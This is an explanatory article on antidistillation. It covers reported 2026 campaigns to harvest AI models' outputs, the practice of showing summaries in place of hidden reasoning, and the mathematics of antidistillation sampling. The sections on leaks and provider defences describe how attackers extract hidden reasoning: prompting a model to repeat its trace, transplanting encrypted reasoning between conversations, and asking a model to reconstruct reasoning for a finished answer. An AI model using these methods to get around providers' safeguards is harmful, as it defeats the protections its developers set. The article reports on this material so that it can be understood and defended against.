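# Altering a model's visible reasoning to hinder unauthorized distillation

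## How reasoning traces teach other models, and why owners object

Antidistillation means changing what a language model shows its users so that a competitor gains less by training another model on it. It mainly concerns the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all complained that outsiders collect their models' output in bulk to build rival models. US government agencies now advise such companies to respond by altering some of their models' replies.

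### From tokens to traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of output takes several hundred rounds.

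A reasoning model runs the same loop but writes a trace before its answer. Developers instil this habit largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The resulting traces contain false starts, checks and changes of plan. They also help the model reach its answer. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result later without having to work it out again in a single step.

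Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), describes it as a cheap way to move skills from large, expensive models to small ones with little loss of performance; the Forum is the industry body of the large AI developers. A company that owns the teacher can have the student copy the teacher's full table of probabilities at every step. A distiller on the outside usually gets only the text, and works with supervised fine-tuning: it takes a question and the teacher's reply, and adjusts the student until the student would produce that reply token by token. The quantity that training drives down is

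loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's text and p is the probability the student gives it. A token that the student already rated at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it rated at 0.02 adds about 3.9. Training therefore pushes hardest at the places where the teacher's text departs from what the student would have written.

Take a small problem. A ticket costs £14, groups of more than ten get 25% off, and twelve people come. What do they pay? A distiller might hold either of two records of the teacher's reply:

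- **Answer only:** £126.
- **Trace and answer:** Twelve is more than ten, so the discount applies. Full price is 12 × 14 = 168. A quarter of 168 is 42, and 168 − 42 = 126. Check: £14 less a quarter is £10.50, and 12 × 10.50 = 126. So £126.

The first record, which has only the answer, corrects the student on a token or two. The student can learn it through any change that makes "126" more likely after this question, including memorization, and few of those changes help when the next question has nine people and a £17 ticket. The second record corrects the student at every step of the working: test the condition first, multiply, take the quarter, subtract. A middling student can nearly do each of these steps already, and each recurs in thousands of other problems. The student also learns to write out and check its steps, which lets it use more computation on new questions. The distiller can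 still use the bare answer as a filter, to discard traces that end in the wrong number.

### Permitted and unauthorized distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post in which it also made its first detailed accusations of unauthorized distillation. Some providers sell distillation as a service within their own range of models. Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, often let others train on its output too. American and Chinese companies both train on output from the other country's models. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to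 Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Unauthorized distillation, which the industry also calls adversarial distillation, is distillation that the teacher model's owner has not permitted. Companies define it slightly differently. OpenAI, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, applies the term to any systematic, unpermitted use of a model's replies or traces to build, copy or improve a different model. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reserves "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. A graduate student who breaks the terms of service by fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand Claude replies falls outside Anthropic's definition and arguably inside OpenAI's, but altered traces would reach the student in either case.

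### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. Anthropic said DeepSeek collected just over 150,000, but sought reasoning traces directly by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and other infrastructure data, and in some cases on what other companies had seen.

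The reported numbers then grew quickly. The Next Web's article *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* described a letter from Anthropic to senators and White House officials. In it, Anthropic reported nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through nearly 25,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. By September, Anthropic was naming seven Chinese labs.

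| Accused lab | Exchanges | Period (2026) | Activity Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Forcing Claude to write its reasoning inside text tags; converting the result into fine-tuning data for Qwen |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Passing its own customers' requests to Claude; extracting traces from the saved replies |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Much the same, with users of coding tools as the source |
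| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaning captured traces; grading and filtering training data |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replaying its users' sessions through Claude for fine-tuning and RL |
| SenseTime | no count | | Buying transcripts from resellers |
| MiniMax | no count | | Running a resale service through a shell company |

These counts don't all measure the same thing. An exchange is one request and its reply, and many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had, and an unknown share of Moonshot's served customers who thought they were talking to Kimi. The Alibaba figure is five times the one in the letter, for a partly overlapping period, so either the campaign grew over the summer or Anthropic got better at recognizing it.

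The table also shows the limits of altering traces. Some labs have Claude grade their own models' answers, as DeepSeek did according to the February account and Zhipu and Xiaomi did later. These labs want the grades, which can still be accurate when the trace is garbled. Other traffic is hard to tell from ordinary use because the lab is forwarding real customers' questions. That makes it harder for an owner to identify distillers, which it must do to give worse traces only to them.

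OpenAI's case is much smaller. The company first saw the activity in early July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and got the model to transcribe it in another. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, offered no technical evidence for this. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used nearly the same trick against Claude. That makes the method easy to believe, but it supports OpenAI's attribution less, since the companies share intelligence about such incidents and their accounts may not be independent. Google also complained of a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests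 to Gemini, as The Decoder reports in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and write that distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy.

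Two details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, after that period, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates as printed are inconsistent. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same charge in July, in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's own case study of Moonshot, however, lists Opus, an older line of models, as the main target.

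China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a response to American threats of sanctions over Kimi K3. The spokesperson said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, since many US companies have distilled Chinese models. The statement predates the September reports, so it does not address their details. Johnson's publication asked Moonshot for comment on the OpenAI case, but his article includes no reply.

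### What the owners say they lose

One complaint is financial. Training a frontier model means paying for computing power, data and years of research, and Anthropic argues that a distiller gets powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. The distiller can then charge less than the firm it learned from. Fortune lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens and Fable at $50, though such a price gap can have many causes besides distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios made a similar argument about national competition in an April 2026 memo, saying that foreign firms can release models that appear to match American ones at a far lower cost.

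The other complaint is about safety. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and add filters to block them. A distiller collects solutions to coding and mathematics problems, but not the refusals or the filters. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in its own experiments a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If the distilled model's weights are public, nobody can make every user run it with filters.

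The safety complaint applies only if the distiller chooses to neglect its own safeguards. A lab that built an equally capable model from scratch and skipped the safety work would pose the same danger. Distillation lets a lab that skips this work reach that capability sooner. Both complaints therefore depend on how much capability actually passes from teacher to student.

### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

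The agencies give no figure for this, but they call distillation the core of these firms' strategy, not just an addition to it. They write that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line, since that number had convinced markets that a frontier model could be built cheaply. DeepSeek's technical report gives the figure as the computing cost of the official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, so it was never the full cost of the model, with or without distillation.

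Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce points to how quickly Chinese models follow American ones, and to the world-leading abilities it credits some of them with, whereas a model trained by copying should come out later and be weaker than its teacher. The volume of copying can also look modest. At a generous 5,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 750 million tokens, while large models train on trillions. A lab also needs its own engineers, chips and base model to make use of a teacher's traces, and it can use RL to improve a model on checkable problems without a teacher.

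The sceptics' case is also inconclusive. The short interval proves less than the ministry suggests, because when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Token counts are a poor guide too, since fine-tuning comes after the main training and needs far less text. Anthropic says distillation gave significant gains in its own tests from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but again it publishes no numbers. Nor is it neutral, since it sells the product in question and argued in February that distillation campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

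Training the same student model twice, once with the teacher's traces and once without, would show how much the traces helped, but only the accused labs could run this test on the models in dispute. Without it, the agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the collection that distillation is the core of these firms' work. Scale shows how badly the labs wanted the data, but not how much they gained from it. It is hard to doubt that large-scale collection took place, but it is unproven that it accounts for most of what the Chinese labs have achieved. Its contribution probably differs a good deal between a lab that takes 150,000 exchanges and one that takes 151 million.

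### Three ways to alter a trace

Owners ban the accounts they catch, but new accounts replace them, so owners also want to make the collected responses less useful for training other models. One of the agencies' three immediate recommendations is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Owners can't change the final answer much, because customers pay for it to be right. They have more freedom to alter the reasoning trace, and can do so in three ways, which the ticket problem illustrates.

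The owner can let the model reason as usual but **summarize** the reasoning for the user, for example as "Applied the group discount and worked out the total." A student model trained on that summary gets the answer and a rough outline, but none of the arithmetic. This gives the student less to learn from but doesn't harm it.

The owner can **poison during generation**, by changing how each next token is chosen. Among the plausible tokens, the software favours those that would damage a student model trained on them. The owner cannot know which model that will be, so the software estimates the damage on a stand-in called a proxy student. The trace should still arrive at £126, though perhaps by unusual steps.

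The owner can also **rewrite the trace afterwards**. The model finishes an honest trace, and a second step edits the text before release. The edit might cut the line that works out a quarter of 168 and go straight from 168 to 126. A human reader can follow that jump, but a student model would learn to imitate it. Editing after the owner's model has finished leaves its answer unchanged and puts only the visible text at risk, whereas a model that must continue from tokens chosen to harm a student may reach a wrong answer.

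## Showing summaries instead of raw reasoning

Of these alterations, only summarizing is widely used. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw traces since it released its first reasoning model in 2024. Anthropic and Google showed theirs in full at first but later stopped. Summarizing is easy for a provider because it changes only the display, not how the model reasons. Keeping the raw traces hidden is harder, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced new defences to protect them.

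### From o1 to Claude 5

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and showed users a model-written summary of its reasoning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, gave several reasons, only one of which concerned rivals. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning traces itself. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to make its reasoning follow company policy or suit users' preferences. But a model that writes freely may write things that OpenAI would not want it to tell users, so the company hid the traces from them. The announcement also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". The developer Simon Willison, who was unhappy with the decision, took this last phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to be trained on reasoning it had paid to develop (*Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

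OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Those ideas help a distiller as much as an ordinary user. If the answer explains a clever substitution that solves an integral, a student model can learn the substitution without seeing the trace.

For a few months, other developers showed their models' reasoning in full. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did so. Anthropic, which had called the feature experimental and warned that it might change, soon changed it.

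| Model | Date | Reasoning that users see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | Summary |
| Gemini Flash Thinking | December 2024 | Full trace |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Full trace |
| Claude 4 models | from May 2025 | Summary; full trace by special arrangement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Nothing by default; summary on request |
| Claude 5 and later | 2026 | Nothing by default; summary on request |
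| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Summary |

A second model summarizes Claude's reasoning. The model that does the reasoning never sees the summaries, so they can't affect its answer. Anthropic's 2025 developer guide, *extended thinking*, describes the summaries as preserving the key ideas of the original. Their first few lines are more detailed than the rest, to help developers refine their prompts. Amazon also sells access to Claude, and its guide for AWS customers, also called *Extended thinking*, lists "preventing misuse" as a benefit of summaries. That could mean preventing distillation, but it could equally mean preventing users from searching the reasoning for dangerous details that the answer leaves out.

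AWS charges customers for every token of the original reasoning, which they don't see, and nothing for the summary. Suppose Claude writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 700-token answer, and the customer sees a 300-token summary in place of the reasoning. The customer pays for 8,700 output tokens but receives only 1,000.

Anthropic left one way to get the full text of Claude 4's reasoning. It told developers that in "rare cases" a customer who needed this could contact its sales team, and AWS sent such customers to their account team. A distiller could ask too, but it would have to explain its request to a salesperson, and a fraudulent account is meant to avoid that scrutiny.

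Anthropic's developer API stopped returning reasoning text by default with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Claude 5 and later models keep this default. Developers can change one setting to receive a summary of the reasoning. The default hardly slows distillers because they can change the setting too.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that OpenAI still shows users only summaries. The company now calls the hidden text "protected reasoning". In its September account of the July campaign, OpenAI wrote that extracting this text can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Both concerns date back to o1, but OpenAI now devotes far more attention to copying than it did in 2024.

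Google has also moved away from the openness of Gemini Flash Thinking. In *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes researchers who list Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers that conceal their models' reasoning. The researchers say the providers do this to protect intellectual property and limit information leaks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Google has had trouble with distillers too but has not identified particular culprits.

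### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the teacher mistakenly applies the discount in the ticket problem to only the two people beyond the tenth. Ten tickets at £14 come to £140, two at £10.50 come to £21, and the total is £161. After rereading the question, it corrects this and starts again with all twelve people, since the discount is for groups of more than ten. The full price is £168, the discount is £42, and the total is £126. A summary might read, "Applied the group discount to all twelve tickets and worked out the total."

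That summary is accurate, and many customers would rather read it than the trace. But it omits the mistake and the rereading that exposed it. A student model trained on many full traces that include errors and their corrections may begin to check its own work. If it trains on summaries instead, it learns to state the right approach immediately, which it can't do when the right approach isn't obvious.

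The summary also omits the arithmetic, and this changes what the student has to learn. Write q for the question, z for the trace and a for the answer. Training on the full record raises two probabilities:

p(z | q) and p(a | q, z)

The student learns to write the trace, and then to give the answer once the trace is there. Giving the answer is easy, because 126 already stands at the end of the trace and the student only has to copy it. If the distiller has a summary s instead, training raises

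p(s | q) and p(a | q, s)

Now the student can easily write the summary, but giving the answer is hard because none of the numbers 168, 42 and 126 appears in s. The student must get from twelve people, £14 and 25% to £126 within the fixed amount of computation that goes into the next token or two. It may manage that with small numbers, but a long proof or an obscure software bug can take hundreds of steps, and a student can't do them all at once.

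A student trained on summaries also tends to answer new questions after writing only a line or two of outline, since that is the pattern it has copied. It then loses the extra computation that a long trace would have given it, unless the distiller trains it further to write out its own reasoning.

Summaries still contain things worth copying. The outline shows which method suits which kind of problem, and the detailed opening lines of a Claude 4 summary may come close to the original reasoning. The model also gives its full answer, which in programming may be several hundred lines of working code, so a distiller who mainly wants code probably loses less than one who wants mathematical reasoning. In OpenAI's experiment, student models generally did better with full traces than with summaries, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026).

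### How the hidden text leaks

The Frontier Model Forum counts the use of reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation, so distillers have good reason to look for the original trace behind a summary. One of the two places they can look is the current request. The trace is part of the model's context while it writes its answer, so a user can try to prompt the model to repeat it.

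The other is the record of earlier requests. In a long task, the model needs the reasoning it did several steps ago. Providers could store this reasoning on their own servers, but according to the researchers quoted by Schneier, providers instead send it in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The customer has the text but cannot read it. In 2026 the same researchers recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some contained hazardous information that the model's final answer had withheld.

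### Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic announced new defences on 12 October 2026, including a two-stage classifier, an automated filter that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from "early evidence" that the data harvested by distillers has fallen by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a more exact version, in which distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower" numbers of reasoning tokens than before. The figures agree, since a tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%. But the second covers only reasoning text, so a lab could keep using Claude to grade its own model's answers without affecting it.

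The range is also wide, because a fall of 90% leaves ten times as much text escaping as a fall of 99%. Even the smaller amount could be substantial. Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If the new defences had stopped 90% to 99% of those exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained. The lower number is ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. This estimate is crude, because exchanges vary in length and not all of them yielded a trace.

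Anthropic can only count the extraction that it recognizes. If distillers switched to a trick it had not noticed, its count would fall while the extraction continued. The traffic that Anthropic reported also grew enormously during 2026, so a fall measured from the summer peak would look larger than one measured from the spring. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure concerns Anthropic's own platform, so it would exclude anything that distillers obtain from Claude through other companies' clouds.

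One strength of the figure is that it comes from real traffic. The distillers were trying to get the reasoning and had a strong incentive to work around the new filters, conditions that a laboratory test can only imitate.

### OpenAI's layers and its 0.2 percent

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes defences at two levels, individual requests and coordinated campaigns.

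OpenAI trains the model to recognize and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, using past successful attacks as training examples. It also tries to keep the model willing to answer ordinary requests for an explanation. The two kinds of request can be hard to tell apart, since a student asking how to solve an equation and a distiller asking how the model solved it may use similar words. One classifier also checks what the user sends, and another checks what the model sends back, including tool calls. When a model uses a search engine or a file editor, it fills in fields such as a query or a file's contents, and reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

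OpenAI also changed how its interface handles encrypted reasoning. GPT-6.2 ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone alters an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI has also restricted which models can read a saved trace. It made these changes in response to the July campaign, whose operators moved encrypted reasoning between conversations.

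To deal with whole campaigns, investigators look for linked accounts and close them in groups. OpenAI says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Its new usage policies, which took effect on the same day as the document, bar anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using the models or their output to write training data, grade answers or select data. This applies even to someone who does the work for another party and trains nothing. Businesses that resell direct access to the models now need approval first. These rules cover graders and resellers, whom summaries do little to stop.

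日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI measured its defences against extraction by having six AI models act as attackers. Each had only the information available to an outside user and adjusted its approach based on the replies it got. They attacked GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards from its September release, and GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated safeguards. The figures are success rates averaged over the six attackers.

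| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Attackers' success rate fell by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning and about 25 for current reasoning. The first drop is so large partly because attackers in the tests initially extracted earlier reasoning from GPT-6 Astra more than half the time. They succeeded that often even though OpenAI had shut down the July operators, who had also targeted earlier reasoning, before it released the model.

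Both the model and the safeguards differ between the two columns, so the test can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun applying some of the improved safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. Running the same six attackers against that combination would help separate the two effects.

An average can also hide one good attacker. If five of the six failed every time and the sixth succeeded in 1.2% of an equal number of attempts, the average would be 0.2%. A real distiller would choose the sixth and use it many times. The July operators sent 16,000 prompts in two days. If each had been a separate attack, they would have obtained 8,640 traces at a 54% success rate and 32 at 0.2%. Both numbers are probably too high because many attacks take several prompts, but the reduction is still a real gain for OpenAI.

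That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a distiller who finds a request that works can send variations of it through thousands of accounts until OpenAI notices. The low average success rate then matters less than the time OpenAI takes to respond, which the test doesn't measure. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them after each update. This catches old attacks that start working again, but someone still has to spot new ones in live traffic.

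### Escaped text and student ability

Anthropic counts escaped tokens and OpenAI counts successful attacks, but neither count measures how well a student would learn from the reasoning that escaped. The first few thousand worked examples of one kind usually teach a student more than the next few thousand. A distiller that loses 90% of its traces may therefore lose much less than 90% of the benefit, especially if it keeps the best traces and discards repetitive ones.

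The loss could also be greater than it appears from the numbers. If the filters are stricter on difficult or dangerous subjects, so that the remaining traces all concern easy problems, a strong student model may learn almost nothing from them. To find out, a provider would have to train two copies of the same student, one on text that escaped before the new defences and one on text that escaped afterwards, then compare them on problems neither had seen. It would also have to allow for a distiller who uses another model to reconstruct the missing steps.

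### No known use of poisoned traces

No reliable public evidence shows that any provider has deployed trace poisoning. The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have described withhold text, block requests or close accounts. Their summaries are incomplete, and the model that writes them may get details wrong, but neither company presents them as a way to damage a student model. The American agencies' advice in September to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers comes closer to poisoning, but it does not show that any company has done this.

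The lack of evidence offers limited reassurance, because a provider that poisoned its traces would have good reason to keep quiet. An announcement would prompt distillers to look for the altered text and filter it out. Outsiders would also find it hard to check for poisoning. They could send the same questions from an ordinary account and a suspicious-looking one and compare the replies, but a model's replies vary between runs, and deliberate distortions in a short summary are hard to distinguish from careless ones.

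A provider that shows only summaries also has less to poison, though it could still tamper with the summaries or give a false trace to someone trying to extract the real one. Most published proposals for poisoning are meant for providers that want to keep showing the full trace but make it bad training material.

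## Antidistillation sampling: choosing tokens that harm a student

Antidistillation sampling poisons a reasoning trace during generation by making the model more likely to sample tokens that would harm a student trained on it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced the method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (April 2025) and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers still compare newer proposals with it. For example, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses it as a baseline and closely follows its testing procedure.

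The idea of a teacher that harms its students is older than reasoning models. It began with programs that sort pictures.

### The nasty teacher

An image classifier gives a probability to every category on a fixed list. For a photograph of a cat, it might give cat 0.90, dog 0.07 and lorry 0.001. A student learns more from these numbers than from the label "cat" alone, because they also show that cats look more like dogs than like lorries.

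Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, tried to spoil the smaller numbers while keeping the top category right. They trained an ordinary classifier, then a second one of the same design, which they called a nasty teacher. Its training made the following quantity as small as possible (leaving out a scaling factor):

error on the correct labels − ω × KL(nasty, ordinary)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Because the formula subtracts it, training drives the nasty teacher's probabilities away from the ordinary teacher's, while the first term keeps the answers right. The weight ω sets the balance between these two goals. The finished network usually still ranks the correct category first, but it also gives high probabilities to a few unrelated ones. For example, it may give "dog" a high probability for a picture of a bird,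 and a student that copies this learns a false resemblance between the two.

The nasty teacher harmed some students far more than others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the nasty version of the ResNet-18 network scored 77.42%, almost the same as the ordinary version's 77.44%. A small student network, MobileNetV2, scored 69.12% when trained on its own, 73.11% with the ordinary teacher and 3.45% with the nasty one. But a student as large as the teacher fell only from 77.44% to 74.81%. Ma and colleagues suggest that small networks suffer more because they depend more on the teacher's guidance.

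However, training fixes the distortion in the nasty teacher's weights, so a distiller can study its outputs and work out how to reverse it. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) showed two ways to do this. The simpler one flattens the probabilities, so that the false peaks stand out less, and then mixes in the correct label to restore the true peak. The other reuses the nasty teacher's training formula to train a series of further models, each pushed away from the one before. The false peaks differ from model to model but the real resemblances recur, so averaging the outputs recovers part of what the ordinary teacher would have shown. Either method raised a MobileNetV2 student's score from about 3% to about 71%, within two points of a student with an ordinary teacher.

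Neither repair works directly on a language model that releases only text, because the distiller has no table of probabilities to flatten or average. Antidistillation sampling also calculates a new distortion for every token from everything written so far, rather than applying a fixed one.

### How much harm one token does

The defender measures harm on the proxy student. Let θ be the proxy's weights, and let p(v; θ) be the probability that the proxy assigns to v as the next token, given the question and the trace so far.

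The defender also needs a task that it wants students to fail. It sets aside some questions with good traces and computes the proxy's loss on them with the usual fine-tuning formula. This held-out loss, ℓ(θ), is low when the proxy is likely to produce those traces. The defender wants training on the teacher's released text to raise ℓ.

Suppose that the teacher writes token v and a distiller trains the proxy on that single token. One step of training changes the weights to

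θ′ = θ + η ∇ log p(v; θ)

Here η is the size of the step and ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The step therefore makes the proxy more likely to write v in this position. Its side effect on the held-out task is

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(v) is positive, training on v has made the proxy worse at the task.

Computing this directly would be too slow while a customer waits. The Qwen models used in the experiments have a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. For each position in the trace, the defender would have to compute 150,000 possible updates and measure ℓ after each one by running the proxy over a whole dataset. A 500-token trace would require 75 million of these measurements.

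Two mathematical steps remove nearly all of this work. The first uses the fact that for a very small training step, the change in the loss is proportional to the size of the step. Dividing by η and letting η shrink to zero gives

Δ(v)/η → ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log p(v; θ)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The left list gives the direction in which the proxy gets worse at the task, and the right list gives the direction in which training on v would move the proxy. If the two directions roughly agree, the inner product is positive and v is harmful.

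For example, suppose the proxy has only two weights and ∇ℓ is (2, −1). If training on one token moves the weights in the direction (1, 0.5), the dot product with ∇ℓ is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so that token harms the student. If training on another token moves them in the direction (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 − 1 = −3, so that token helps the student and the defender would rather avoid it.

The list on the left is the same for every token, so the defender can compute it once, before serving any customers, and store the result, g. But the list on the right differs for each of the 150,000 candidates.

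### Two copies of the proxy

The second step uses the symmetry of the inner product. The inner product is the rate at which the held-out loss rises as the weights move in the direction that makes v more likely, but it is also the rate at which log p(v) rises as the weights move along g. The second rate takes much less computation to measure, because a single run of a language model gives the probabilities of all the tokens in its vocabulary.

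The defender therefore keeps two slightly altered copies of the proxy, with weights θ + εg and θ − εg, where ε is a small number. It runs both on the trace so far and computes

Δ̂(v) = [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ − εg)] / 2ε

for every token at once. The hat marks this as an estimate, known as a finite difference.

Moving the proxy's parameters slightly along g produces a copy that is worse at the held-out task, and moving them slightly the other way produces a better one. The formula counts a token as harmful when the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does.

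The models store their weights as 16-bit numbers, so if ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two copies. If ε is too large, the copies are too far apart for the difference to match the slope. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 for their main proxy. They also computed the slope without finite differences and got similar results, but sampling ran about eight times slower.

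The larger approximation is in the training step. The formula describes one tiny update on one token, starting from the proxy's original weights. A real student takes thousands of larger steps, which move its weights away from their starting point, and it may be a different model from the proxy. The mathematics alone can't guarantee that a high score means real harm, so Savani and colleagues tracked their students' losses during training on altered traces. Loss fell on those traces but rose on held-out traces, which showed that the students were learning the altered material and getting worse at the task because of it.

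### The adjusted draw

Let T(v) be the teacher's own probability for token v. Ordinary sampling picks v with a probability proportional to exp(log T(v)/τ). The temperature τ controls how adventurous the draw is: a value below 1 favours the likeliest tokens, and a value above 1 gives unlikely ones more of a chance. Antidistillation sampling adds one term:

probability of v ∝ exp(log T(v)/τ + λΔ̂(v))

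The weight λ controls how strongly the added term affects sampling, and λ = 0 restores normal sampling. Savani and colleagues call this term a penalty because it penalizes text that is useful for distillation. The name can mislead, since a token that harms the student has a positive penalty and becomes more likely.

In the ticket problem from earlier, suppose the teacher has written "Twelve is more than ten, so" and is choosing among three continuations. The penalties are invented, and τ = 1.

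| Next token | Teacher's probability | Penalty | Probability at λ = 0.5 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.6 | −1 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| "we" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| "perhaps" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

At λ = 0.5, the software multiplies the teacher's three probabilities by e^−0.5, e^0.25 and e^1, which are about 0.61, 1.28 and 2.72. The results are 0.364, 0.385 and 0.272, and dividing each by their sum, 1.021, gives the figures in the table. The teacher's most probable token is no longer the most likely to be sampled, but all three tokens still can be. At λ = 1, the teacher's least probable token is sampled about half the time.

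The effect of a given λ depends on the temperature. The experiments used τ = 0.6, which gives more weight to the teacher's own probabilities. With that setting and λ = 1, the three probabilities would be about 0.29, 0.41 and 0.30.

The teacher gives almost no probability to most of its vocabulary, which partly protects the text from irrelevant words. At τ = 1, a token with a probability of one in a million can become as likely as one with a probability of 0.6 only if its λΔ̂ is about 13 higher. This happens when λ is large enough, and irrelevant words then start to appear throughout the trace.

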